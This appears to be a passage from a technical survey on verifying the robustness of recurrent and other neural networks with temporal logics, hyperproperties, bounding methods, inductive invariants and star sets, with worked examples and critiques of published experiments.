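### Deviations in time

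All the formulas so far compare the two runs at the same step, so a short delay can count as a large difference. The inputs 1, 0, 2, 0 and their delayed version 0, 1, 0, 2, from the section on networks with memory, differ by 1 at step one, so the weak-until formula allows any difference between their outputs. A driver who accelerates slightly late in an emissions test would make the comparison useless in the same way.

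Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*, allow for this with a time tolerance τ. They compare three ways to define whether two signals are close:

- **Trace conformance** compares values at the same time, as before.
- **Hybrid conformance** requires that for every moment in either signal, the other signal has a value within ε at some moment at most τ away.
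- **Skorokhod conformance** requires one continuous, order-preserving shift of time, by at most τ at any moment, that brings the values within ε.

Trace conformance implies Skorokhod conformance, which implies hybrid conformance. Hybrid conformance ignores order, so with a tolerance of one step it treats the output sequences 0, 1 and 1, 0 as matching, even though one rises and the other falls. Skorokhod conformance is the better choice when order matters.

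A comparison of two signals up to a given time may also cut or extend their ends by up to τ. The delayed inputs in the running example show why this is necessary. The outputs are 1, 0.5, 2.25, 1.125 for the original inputs and 0, 1, 0.5, 2.25 for the delayed ones. The initial 0 has no match within one step, but if we drop it and the final 1.125, the remaining outputs are identical apart from the delay.

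A time tolerance on the inputs makes robustness stricter, because more pairs of runs count as close and each pair's outputs have to match, while a time tolerance on the outputs makes it more lenient. Biewer and colleagues' 2020 paper also links the output timing to the input timing. If one run's inputs are two seconds late, the comparison can first shift the outputs by two seconds and then allow only a small further deviation.

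The paper's logic, HyperSTL*, expresses these comparisons with a freeze operator, which stores the value of one run at a given moment so that the formula can compare it with another run's value at a different moment. Without a time tolerance, the formula for deterministic systems becomes

∀π ∀π′: G((I at every step so far) → O).

This is equivalent to the weak-until formula, and "I at every step so far" corresponds to the bit c in the paired system.

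They applied the theory to a Nissan NV200 van on a test stand, with tolerances of 15 km/h for speed and 180 mg/km for nitrogen oxides. The extended definition let them rearrange segments of the official 1,180-second driving cycle, which a second-by-second comparison would not allow. The extended definition also detected a case of doping that ordinary robust cleanness had missed.

### Real values and a measure of the margin

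Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false statements with comparisons of real numbers, so no rounding is necessary. HyperSTL adds quantifiers over runs. In an earlier version of HyperSTL, each basic comparison could refer to only one run. Biewer and colleagues' 2023 paper allows several runs in one comparison, as in

δ − |y_π − y_π′| ≥ 0,

because the distance between two outputs depends on both.

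STL can give a formula a number as well as a truth value. A comparison such as the one above has the value of its left-hand side. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. G takes the smallest value over all steps, and ∀ takes the smallest over all runs. The formula is true if the result is positive and false if it is negative. If the result is zero, the formula may be true or false.

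For pairs of runs with close inputs, the value of ∀π ∀π′: G(O) is δ minus the largest output gap. In the running example with ε = 0.1, the gap approaches 0.2, so the value is 0.05 for δ = 0.25 and −0.01 for δ = 0.19. For δ = 0.2, the value is zero, although the formula is true.

Such a number can guide a search for counterexamples, which changes the inputs step by step to lower the value until it becomes negative. With the full weak-until formula, however, the number can be misleading. Suppose the inputs of two runs of the unstable network with factor 1.1 differ by 0.09 at every step. After 50 steps the outputs are about 105 apart, but the formula's value is only −0.01. The formula would become true if the first input difference grew by slightly more than 0.01, and the value measures the distance to this easiest way of satisfying the formula, so it is almost no indication of how much the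 outputs differ.

Biewer and colleagues avoid this by restricting the search to inputs that stay close to the reference throughout. The formula then reduces to G(O), but the search misses rare cases like the empty fuel tank. They applied the method to two Audi A6 diesel cars, using emissions predicted from recorded trips and speed profiles within 15 km/h of the official cycle.

| Car | Predicted emissions on the official cycle | κ_o | Emissions on the worst profile found | Value of the formula |
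|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 model | 86 mg/km | 88 mg/km | 182 mg/km | −8 |
| 2021 model | 9 mg/km | 40 mg/km | 11 mg/km | 38 |

The negative value for the 2020 car is a predicted violation. Biewer and colleagues had not yet driven the profile to confirm it. For the 2021 car, 100 searches found nothing worse than 11 mg/km. That makes a violation less likely but does not rule one out, since the searches cover only some of the possible profiles and the predictions may be wrong.

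## Temporal logics adapted to neural networks

In the formulas so far, time means the steps of a run. Some temporal logics designed for neural networks use the same operators but treat the order of the network's layers as time.

| Logic | Kind of network | One step of "time" |
|---|---|---|
| ReTL | feedforward, with ReLU | one layer |
| BLTL | binarized | one block of layers |
| LTLf[x] | recurrent, with ReLU | one position in the input or output sequence |

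Temporal logic is still uncommon in this field. Four of the twelve approaches compared in *Model checking deep neural networks* use a temporal logic to specify properties, and all four deal with networks without memory.

### ReTL: layers as time

*Verifying ReLU Neural Networks from a Model Checking Perspective* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReLU temporal logic, or ReTL. Its basic expressions are vectors, either constants or variables such as an arbitrary input x. The expression ○ᵏt is the result of passing the vector t through the next k layers, and t[i] is the i-th component of t. Expressions can also be added together or multiplied by fixed matrices.

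A formula combines comparisons between expressions using "and", "or", "not", the operators X (next) and U (until), and the quantifiers ∀x ("for every vector x") and ∃x ("for some vector x"). In the small feedforward network from the background section, the input (1, 2) gives the hidden vector ○(1, 2) = (0, 1.5) and the output ○²(1, 2) = 3.

Liu and colleagues describe local robustness as the requirement that all inputs in a region have the same class. One of their formulas has this form, for a network with ℓ layers:

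∀x: x[2] > 5 → (○^ℓ x[1] > ○^ℓ x[k] for every k ≥ 2).

In words, class 1 gets the highest score on every input whose second feature is above 5. To get classification robustness around x₀, we replace "x[2] > 5" with the condition that each component of x lies within ε of the same component of x₀.

ReTL can also express global standard robustness, because one formula may contain two input variables:

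∀x ∀x′: (−ε ≤ x − x′ ≤ ε) → (−δ ≤ ○^ℓ x − ○^ℓ x′ ≤ δ).

The small feedforward network satisfies this property for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.6. Naming two inputs here serves the same purpose as naming two runs in HyperLTL.

The temporal operators themselves add little, because a feedforward network has a fixed number of layers and we can replace U with a finite list of cases, one per layer. U can also make a formula meaningless. In Liu and colleagues' example, (x > ○v) U (x > 1), the length of ○v depends on the current layer, so at some layers the formula compares vectors of different lengths.

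ReTL cannot represent sequences of inputs, so it cannot describe the steps of a recurrent network. It can express Lipschitz robustness only for the L1 and L∞ norms, because other norms are not piecewise linear.

Liu and colleagues prove that a program can decide any ReTL formula whose quantifiers switch between ∀ and ∃ at most once, using memory that grows at most exponentially with the number of hidden units. For formulas with only ∀, such as the robustness formulas above, polynomial memory is enough, but the running time may still be exponential.

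They tried the method on six small networks with random weights. One formula is true if some input with x[1] < 5 gives two classes exactly equal scores, and they call such an input an adversarial example. However, the scores change continuously with the input, so a tie must exist whenever the network assigns both classes to inputs in that region, and finding one doesn't show that the network is fragile.

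### BLTL: blocks of a binarized network

In a binarized network, the signals between blocks of layers take only two values, written here as 0 and 1. This saves memory and computing time on small devices. Tao, Liu and colleagues define BLTL, a temporal logic for such networks, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023). The expression ▷ᵏt stands for the result of passing the bit vector t through the next k blocks. Formulas are built from comparisons using "not", "or", X ("next") and U ("until"). Since there are finitely many bit vectors of a given length, ∀x is shorthand for an "and" with one case per vector.

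Their formula for local robustness around an input u is

∀x ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ: Σᵢ (x[i] ⊕ u[i]) ≤ ε → N(x) = N(u).

The term x[i] ⊕ u[i] is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they agree, so the sum counts the differing bits. The formula means that the network N gives the same answer for u and every input that differs from u in at most ε bits. For a 100-bit picture and ε = 4, this covers about 4.1 million altered pictures.

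BLTL cannot express how far the original, real-valued input has moved. A grey pixel close to the cut-off between 0 and 1 flips after a tiny change in brightness, while a much darker pixel flips only after a large change, but each flip counts as one bit in the formula.

Tao and colleagues also want to specify single blocks. For the property "some block turns every 4-bit input x ≥ a into a", they write

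∀x ∈ {0, 1}⁴: F(x ≥ a → x = a),

where F means "at this or some later step". This formula does not express the property, because under their own definitions x is a fixed vector that no block changes. If x is greater than a, the part in brackets is false at every block of every network. The correct version is F(∀x: x ≥ a → ▷x = a), which applies the block to x and requires the same block to work for every x.

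A BLTL formula can be used to construct a network instead of checking a finished one. A solver looks for input-output pairs for each block that together satisfy the formula, and training then fits the blocks to these pairs. The robustness experiment used 30 handwritten digits reduced to 100 bits each, three network designs and four values of ε, and a separate network was built for each of the 360 combinations. Since 4.1 million cases were too many for the solver, the universal quantifier (∀) was replaced with 100 sampled pictures.

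In a test with 100 samples per case, the share of altered pictures that changed the network's answer fell by an average of 43.45%, 22.12% and 16.95% for the three designs. Average accuracy fell from 82.62% to 81.33%, from 84.28% to 81.72% and from 83.50% to 78.75%. These networks do not provably satisfy the formula, because the specification and the test both used samples, and the final retraining on the full dataset could undo part of the construction. Each network was also designed to be robust around only one picture.

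### LTLf[x]: positions in a sequence

*Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) returns to time in the usual sense. Its logic, LTLf[x], describes finite sequences of vectors. In this logic, x means the vector at the current position, and Xx means the next one. Expressions combine these vectors and constants through addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. Formulas compare expressions and combine the comparisons with "not", "or", X and U, from which we can define F and G.

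After the end of the sequence, x counts as zero. The formula G(Xx ≥ x) therefore does not express "the sequence never decreases". It is false for 1, 2, 3, because at the last position it compares 3 with the zero that follows. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by listing the comparisons between neighbouring positions one by one.

#### The triple

A verification problem has the form

(φ {N} ψ)ₖ.

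Here φ is a precondition on the input sequence, N is the network, ψ is a postcondition on the output sequence and k is the length of both sequences. The notation follows that of Hoare triples, which computer scientists use to state what a program guarantees about its results.

We can write local standard robustness of the running example this way. For the reference inputs 1, 0, 2 and ε = 0.1, the conditions are:

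- φ: |x − 1| ≤ 0.1 and |Xx| ≤ 0.1 and |XXx − 2| ≤ 0.1
- ψ: |x − 1| ≤ δ and |Xx − 0.5| ≤ δ and |XXx − 2.25| ≤ δ

The variable x is the current input in φ and the current output in ψ. The numbers 1, 0.5 and 2.25 are the reference outputs. Liang and colleagues' networks use ReLU, but adding ReLU to the running example changes nothing here because its state stays positive.

We can pose two problems about the triple. The yes-or-no problem is to decide whether every output sequence produced by an admissible input satisfies ψ. As we saw, the answer for this reference run is yes for δ = 0.2 and no for δ = 0.17.

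The other problem is to compute a ratio. Let R be the set of all output sequences that admissible inputs can produce. The ratio is

volume of the part of R that satisfies ψ / volume of R.

For δ = 0.17, it is 23,999/24,000, or about 99.996%. The violations occupy a tiny corner of the output set, where all three input changes are close to their limits and have the same sign. Random disturbances would almost never produce such changes, but an attacker could choose them deliberately.

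Liang and colleagues call the ratio the probability that the postcondition holds when the precondition does, which is misleading if read as the share of inputs that lead to a good output. Take the one-step network y = x + 9·ReLU(x − 0.9) with inputs between 0 and 1. The condition y ≤ 0.9 holds for 90% of the inputs, but the outputs range from 0 to 1.9, so the ratio is 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. This discrepancy does not arise in the running example because it preserves volumes.

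The ratio can also be 100% when some inputs violate the condition. The network y = ReLU(x − 0.5) returns 0 for half of the same inputs, which violates the condition y > 0, but the ratio is still 100% because the single output point 0 has no volume.

To compute the ratio, their tool samples points from a box around the output set and traces each one back to check whether an admissible input can produce it. Their formula requires 18,445 usable points for an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence.

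#### Robustness experiments

Their robustness condition concerns the class instead of the output values. When every input may change, the precondition is

−ε < eⱼᵀ(Xⁱx − ρᵢ) < ε for every step i and component j.

Here Xⁱx is the i-th input, ρᵢ is the i-th input of the reference sequence, and eⱼᵀ selects component j. The postcondition is that the original class still has the higher score at the last step. In words, if every number in the input sequence stays within ε of its reference value, the final class stays the same.

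They tested versions of this condition in which the inputs change at only one step. The networks N1, N2 and N3 have random weights. N1 has two hidden layers of 3 units and reads three inputs of two numbers each. N2 has four hidden layers with 34 units in total, and N3 reads six inputs of eight numbers each.

| Network | Step | Components changed | Change | Class always the same? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
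| N1 | 3 | first | −0.20 | yes | 100% |
| N1 | 3 | first | +0.10 | no | 70.5% |
| N1 | 3 | both | −0.10 | no | 99.3% |
| N1 | 3 | both | +0.10 | no | 87.0% |
| N1 | 2 | both | +0.10 | yes | 100% |
| N1 | 2 | both | −0.45 | no | 99.6% |
| N2 | 1 | first | +0.10 | no | 88.4% |
| N2 | 1 | second | −0.20 | no | 71.7% |
| N2 | 1 | both | −0.05 | yes | 100% |
| N3 | 3, 4, 5 or 6 | all | −0.10 | yes | 100% |

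Checking took about 1 second on average for N1, 6 seconds for N2 and 15 seconds for N3. For N1, the tool also found concrete counterexamples. Lowering one number at the last step from −2.33 to −2.39 changes the class. The third row of the table covers this change, even though its ratio is 99.3%.

N1 tolerates an increase of 0.10 at step two but not at step three. This would fit a network whose memory fades, but the result comes from a single input sequence in a single random network.

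#### Temporal properties

The logic can also describe the order of events, which most earlier work on recurrent networks ignored. Liang and colleagues checked three such properties on two tiny networks that read three numbers one after another.

| If the inputs satisfy... | ...then the outputs satisfy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| each input is at least as large as the one before | class 2 at the last step | 17.4% |
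| the second input is at most 0 | the first score falls at every step | 69.43% |
| the first input is at most the second | class 2 at the last step | 100% |

Only the last property holds for all admissible inputs. Each check took less than half a second. Since the weights were random, there was no reason to expect any of these properties to hold, so the experiment mainly shows what the logic can express.

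#### What the triple cannot express

In the triple, φ concerns only inputs and ψ only outputs, so no comparison can contain both. Lipschitz robustness requires such a comparison. The weak-until formula also mixes inputs and outputs, but the triple can express the whole-run formula, which is equivalent to the weak-until formula when the network is deterministic and its inputs are unrestricted.

The triple also describes one run at a time, so global robustness requires the paired system. Because k is fixed, a proof for three steps does not cover a fourth. Liang and colleagues leave sequences of unbounded length, other activation functions and networks of practical size to future work.

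### An early attempt with sampling

Vengertsev and Sherman (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, defined temporal safety properties for recurrent networks. They modelled a network as a labelled transition system (a set of states connected by labelled arrows) and distinguished state properties from temporal ones. They then used random sampling to estimate how far two networks satisfied these properties.

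Both networks satisfied the state properties better than the temporal ones. Checking the state properties usually required only a small fraction of the model, while checking the temporal properties required up to 20% of its computations. Because these estimates come from samples, they cannot prove that no violation exists.

### Two meanings of "robustness"

In signal temporal logic (STL), the "robustness" of a formula is the numerical score from the previous section, which measures how far one signal is from violating the formula or, if the score is negative, from satisfying it. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) give the example G(f(t) ≤ 1.1) in *RTAMT*. A signal that peaks at 1.052 has a score of 0.048, and one that peaks at 1.298 has −0.198. The robustness of a network, by contrast, concerns how much its output changes when its input does.

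The running example shows the difference on the inputs 1, 0, 2. Suppose the output must never exceed 2.4, which we write as G(y ≤ 2.4).

| Step | Output y | Distance to the limit, 2.4 − y | Output if every input rises by 0.1 | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.15 | 2.425 | 0.175 |

The STL score of the original output is 0.15, the smallest distance to the limit. The network's robustness concerns the last column, where the largest gap is 0.175. Because this gap exceeds 0.15, the perturbed output violates the limit and has a score of −0.025.

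A high score does not mean a network is robust. If the unstable network with factor 1.1 receives only zeros, its output stays at 0 and the score is 2.4. If every input rises by 0.1, the output reaches about 116 after fifty steps and the score falls to about −114.

If a network is standard robust with tolerance δ, perturbations change the score of G(y ≤ c) by at most δ. Every perturbed run is therefore guaranteed to respect the limit c if the reference run has a score of at least δ. In the running example, δ is 0.2, so a limit of 2.5 instead of 2.4 is sufficient because it gives the reference run a score of 0.25.

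Yamaguchi and colleagues' tool also supports a version of STL that separates inputs from outputs. Its "output robustness" keeps the inputs fixed and measures only how far the outputs would have to move. This solves the problem with scoring the weak-until formula. The two runs of the unstable network that scored only −0.01 in the previous section score about −105 with the inputs fixed.

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) turn an STL formula into a feedforward ReLU network. If ReLU networks also describe the controller and the machine it controls, checking the formula reduces to computing which values the combined network can reach.

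### RobTL: distances inside the logic

STL scores a single signal, while the robustness temporal logic of Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2022), in *RobTL*, compares a system's normal behaviour with its behaviour under a disturbance. They designed it for machines that software controls, such as engines, but its formulas suit recurrent networks too. The basic statement is

Δ(exp, p) ≤ η,

where p is a perturbation, exp describes how to measure the distance between the normal and the perturbed behaviour, and η is a limit between 0 and 1. The signs <, ≥ and > may replace ≤. Larger formulas use "not", "and" and "until" with time limits.

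To measure distance, the user supplies a penalty function ρ, which gives each state a number from 0 (as desired) to 1. The atomic distance <^ρ is the amount by which the perturbed system does worse than the normal one. The operator A^I takes the largest distance over a time interval I, so it corresponds to "always".

In the running example, let the inputs lie between 0 and 2. The outputs then stay below 4, and we can use the penalty y/4. If p adds 0.1 to the state at three successive steps, the largest output gap is again 0.175. The largest distance is 0.175/4, or about 0.044, so

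Δ(A^[0,2] <^ρ, p) ≤ 0.05

is true. If p subtracts 0.1 instead, the outputs and their penalties fall, so this one-sided distance is 0. Measuring that change requires the opposite distance, >^ρ.

Castiglioni and colleagues also express recovery, which they call adaptability:

Δ(<^ρ, p) ≤ η₁ → Δ(A^[τ,h] <^ρ, p) ≤ η₂.

In words, if the perturbation initially makes the system worse by at most η₁, then from time τ until the end of the analysis at time h, the system is worse by at most η₂.

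RobTL has no quantifier over perturbations, so each formula must specify particular ones, such as an attack that makes an engine's temperature readings too low for a given number of steps. Standard robustness covers every input change within ε, so a single RobTL formula generally cannot express it.

For systems with random behaviour, RobTL compares the probability distributions of states at each time, not individual runs. Suppose a system's state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and a perturbation swaps the two values. Every run changes, but the distribution stays the same, so the distance between the original and perturbed distributions is 0. This is acceptable only if users care about how often each outcome occurs rather than about individual outcomes.

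The checking program estimates these distances from simulations. If the limit η falls within the margin of statistical error, the answer is "unknown".

### From "on all paths" to a probability

A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model can produce any text unless sampling excludes unlikely tokens. The property "on all paths, the text never contains X" is then false for every X.

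Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "on all paths" with a bound on probability. For example, P≥0.99(G φ) means that the probability that φ holds at every step is at least 99%. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies PCTL to text generation. Each partial text is a state, and each possible next token is a transition with its own probability. A scoring program labels every state, for instance by counting male and female words.

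Since a model may have tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at every step, the analysis keeps only the most likely ones, adding tokens until their probabilities total at least α or there are k of them. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state, where the analysis stops.

For texts that begin "The player won because", they set α = 0.8 and k = 15 and looked five tokens ahead. The text from Mistral-7B leaned male at some step with a probability of 3.65% and female with a probability of 0.30%. For Gemma-2B, the figures were 0.20% and 0.01%. After the opening words of *Lolita*, the next five tokens closely matched the novel with a probability of 33% for Gemma-7B and 6% for Gemma-2B. The Mistral model had about 255,000 states, and the male-bias check took more than 13 hours.

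These figures are exact only for the reduced model. If every step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 33%, and the other 67% ends up in terminal states. As long as terminal states do not count as satisfying φ, the results are lower bounds on the true probabilities.

The cut-off matters most in the readability test, which used α = 0.6, k = 3 and ten tokens. Gemma-2B stayed above the required readability with a probability of 1.58%, and Llama-2-7B with a probability of 0.00%. Gross and colleagues conclude that Gemma's text is slightly more readable. But if each step keeps 60% of the probability, only 0.6% is left after ten steps. They also found that Llama spreads its probability over more tokens, so the cut-off removes more of its possible texts. The difference between the models' results may therefore have little to do with readability.

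In their test closest to robustness, Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with the near-synonyms "athlete", "champ", "contestant" and "jock". Male-leaning text was much more probable for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock". PCTL can compare each of these probabilities with a fixed number but not with one another, so the researchers had to compare the four words outside the logic.

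## Proving or refuting the formula

Proving robustness means showing that the paired system satisfies AG(c → O), where c is true as long as the inputs have stayed within ε of each other and O means that the outputs differ by at most δ. The proof has to cover every step of every pair of runs. A single pair refutes the formula if, at some step, the outputs differ by more than δ although the inputs have stayed within ε of each other.

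### Why the two runs need a joint analysis

Suppose all inputs of the running example, h_t = 0.5·h_(t−1) + x_t, lie between −1 and 1. Its state then stays between −2 and 2, because 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. A verifier that bounds each copy of the network separately can show only that both outputs lie in this range, so its bound on the difference between them is 4, twenty times δ = 0.2.

The gap could approach 4 only if one copy received inputs near 1 at every step and the other received inputs near −1. Those inputs differ by much more than the allowed 0.1, but computing a separate range for each copy leaves out that limit. Subtracting one update from the other, as in the section on networks with memory, cancels the shared part of the input and shows that the gap stays within 0.2.

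| Step | Gap allowed by separate bounds | Gap allowed by tracking the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.175 |
| In the long run | 4 | 0.2 |

The network h_t = ReLU(0.5·h_(t−1) + x_t) has the same bound, because ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers.

An exact solver can also work with the two copies directly if it is given the constraint |x − x′| ≤ ε and the equations of both networks.

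### A proof for all time

The bound of 0.2 came from summing a geometric series. An inductive invariant gives a shorter proof, and one that a computer can check without knowing about series. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, list three conditions that such an invariant must meet:

1. Every starting state satisfies it.
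2. If a state satisfies it, so does every possible next state.
3. No state that satisfies it violates the property.

For the running example, the invariant is "if c is true, then |h − h′| ≤ 0.2". Both copies start at 0, so the gap is 0 and the first condition holds. The second condition also holds. If c stays true, the next gap is at most 0.5·0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. If c becomes false, it stays false, and the invariant is trivially true from then on. The third condition holds because the invariant is the property itself.

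This proves robustness for infinitely many pairs of runs of any length. If the factor were 1.1 instead of 0.5, a bound B would have to satisfy 1.1·B + 0.1 ≤ B, which no positive B does.

A property can be true without being inductive. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units and output h₁, and each step replaces h₁ with 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ and h₂ with 0.5h₂ + x. For ε = 0.1, the output gap never exceeds 0.8. But "the gap in h₁ is at most 0.8" fails the second condition because it allows any gap in h₂, and a gap of 10 there would produce a gap of about 20 in h₁ one step later. Adding "the gap in h₂ is at most 0.2" makes the property inductive, because 0.5·0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 and 0.5·0.8 + 2·0.2 = 0.8.

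The shape of the invariant matters too. Suppose each step replaces h₁ with 0.5h₁ + 0.6h₂ + x and h₂ with −0.6h₁ + 0.5h₂. Without input, this rotates the state and shrinks it by 22%, so the network is a contraction. No box, meaning a pair of separate limits b₁ and b₂ on the two gaps, is inductive, because the second unit requires b₂ ≥ 1.2b₁ and the first requires b₂ < 0.84b₁. A disc of radius 0.46 is inductive, because 0.781·0.46 + 0.1 < 0.46. A tool that tries only boxes would therefore fail to prove that this network is robust.

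### What each method guarantees

The methods below differ in what a positive answer means and in how many steps it covers.

| Method | Sound? | Complete? | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling with an exact solver | yes | yes | fixed number |
| Interval or linear bounds | yes | no | fixed number |
| Linear bounds with a limited number of case splits | yes | no | fixed number |
| Exact star sets | yes | yes | fixed number |
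| Relaxed star sets | yes | no | fixed number |
| Inductive invariants | yes | no | all |
| Learned automaton | no, only a statistical guarantee | no | sequences of any length over a finite alphabet |

"Complete" assumes unlimited time and memory. The entries for unrolling and exact star sets also assume ReLU or another activation made of straight pieces.

### Unrolling to a fixed length

For a fixed number of steps, we can turn a recurrent network into a feedforward one by making a copy of the recurrent layer for each step. For three steps, the running example becomes y₃ = 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃. A feedforward verifier can then check the resulting network.

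Exact verifiers often use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities when some of the numbers must be whole. To encode y = ReLU(z), where z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, we add a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

These inequalities force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. A network with n hidden units has up to k·n switches after k steps, so the solver may have 2^(kn) combinations to check, though it can usually rule out most of them in groups.

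Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, introduced this approach for recurrent networks used as controllers. Their network had 16 hidden ReLU units and balanced a pendulum. They asked whether the pendulum, starting anywhere in a small range of positions, would be at most a given angle to the left of vertical after n steps.

One way to unroll the network multiplies all inputs by their weights in the first layer and passes the results along until they are needed. Another passes the raw inputs along and multiplies each one at its own step. For eight steps, the first encoding has 11,130 variables and took between 240 and 693 seconds, depending on the angle. The second has 4,970 variables and took about 0.7 seconds. Both encodings describe the same network, so the choice of encoding alone changed the running time by a factor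 of several hundred.

The method also found a case in which the pendulum started perfectly upright, the network pushed it in the same direction three times in a row, and it fell past the limit of π/70.

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, dropped the intermediate feedforward network and wrote the constraints for each step in terms of the state after the previous step, which needs fewer variables. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, then added bounds that are quick to compute and settle some switches in advance. They compared all three methods on a network that lands a simulated spacecraft and has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The table gives the time in seconds to check three limits on the craft's tilt after a given number of steps.

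| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Step-by-step constraints (2023) | With quick bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the improvement over the 2023 method at larger numbers of steps as about an order of magnitude, but in their figures it is a factor of 1.3 to 4.1 from the fourth step on. The gains are much larger in the first three steps, where the quick bounds sometimes settle the question alone.

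Their method accepts several agents, which suits robustness. The paired system can be modelled as two agents that run the same network, with an environment that gives them inputs at most ε apart and records their outputs. But their experiments test only properties of single runs, so they don't show how much extra computation the second copy would require.

### Intervals, linear bounds and case splits

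A faster method computes a range for every unit instead of solving for exact values. The simplest version, interval propagation, starts from the range of each input and computes the range of each unit in the next layer, and so on through the network. It is sound because the true values always lie inside the ranges, but incomplete because it does not track how the units' values are related.

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a small recurrent network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1:

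- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- z_t = ReLU(z_(t−1) + y₁ − y₂), with z₀ = 0

Since y₁ can never exceed y₂, z stays at 0 forever. Interval propagation gives only the bounds y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≥ 0, so its upper bound on z grows by 1 at every step.

Linear bounds keep part of the relation. Since x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, y₁ is at most 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.5, the line joining the ends of the ReLU curve on this interval. As y₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂, the difference y₁ − y₂ is at most 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, and therefore at most 0.5.

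Splitting into cases recovers the exact answer. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁. Otherwise, y₁ = 0 and y₁ − y₂ = −x₁ − x₂, so the difference is not positive in either case.

| Upper bound on z | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds with one split per step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Intervals are too coarse to check whether z is at most 2 after three steps, but linear bounds suffice. After five steps, linear bounds alone also fail.

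#### Choosing which units to split

Lin and Hong apply linear bounds to whole recurrent classifiers and then split a few units. Their bound works backwards through time:

1. Compute a range for the incoming sum of every hidden unit at every step.
2. Enclose each activation function between two straight lines over that range. For a ReLU unit whose range runs from −0.04 to 0.09, both lines have a slope of about 0.69, and the upper one is 0.028 higher.
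3. To bound a class score from above, start at the output and replace each activation with its upper line if it has a positive coefficient and its lower line if it has a negative one. Repeat for each earlier step, until only the inputs remain.
4. The result is linear in the inputs, so its maximum is its value on the clean sequence plus ε times the size of the coefficients at each step.

The classifier is robust if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. With ReLU, only units whose range includes both negative and positive values cause errors. In a recurrent network, an error at an early step carries into all later steps.

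When the bounds don't settle the formula, the program picks one of these units and treats its positive and negative ranges as separate cases. In Lin and Hong's worked example, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and a rival at most 0.21, so the bounds don't prove that the correct class scores higher. After one split at the first step, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19 in the positive case, and the bounds are 0.27 and 0.17 in the negative case. The correct class therefore scores higher in both cases, which proves the original claim.

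Splitting every such unit would produce far too many cases, so the program ranks the units using SHAP, which estimates how much each value contributed to an output. It considers the five highest-ranked units, earliest steps first, and makes at most 31 splits.

Lin and Hong raised ε in steps of 0.001 until the bounds alone failed to certify the sequence, then checked whether splitting could certify it at that ε. The table shows how many of these ReLU cases splitting certified.

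| Data | Sequence length | 16 hidden units | 128 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures, read in pieces | 8 | 24 of 43 | 25 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, read in pieces | 32 | 18 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes of digits | 30 | 20 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes of digits | 45 | 5 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

On small LSTMs, splitting recovered up to 38 of 49 cases for sequences of two steps, but only 8 to 15 of 50 for sequences of seven steps. Longer sequences are harder because 31 splits remove a smaller share of the accumulated error. A recovered case may be a very small gain, because the test only shows that the certified ε rose by at least 0.001.

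These networks are tiny compared with the largest feedforward networks that verifiers attempt, such as VGG-16.

### Star sets

Another way to keep the relations between units is to compute the set of all states the network can reach. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) represents these sets as stars. A star has a centre and a list of directions, with linear constraints on how far one may move in each direction.

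For the running example with reference inputs 1, 0, 2, write α₁, α₂ and α₃ for the changes to the three inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The reachable states are

- after step 1: 1 + α₁
- after step 2: 0.5 + 0.5α₁ + α₂
- after step 3: 2.25 + 0.25α₁ + 0.5α₂ + α₃.

The star set keeps a separate term for every input change, so each difference can be traced to the input changes that caused it. At step three, this gives the exact bound of 0.175 on the output change.

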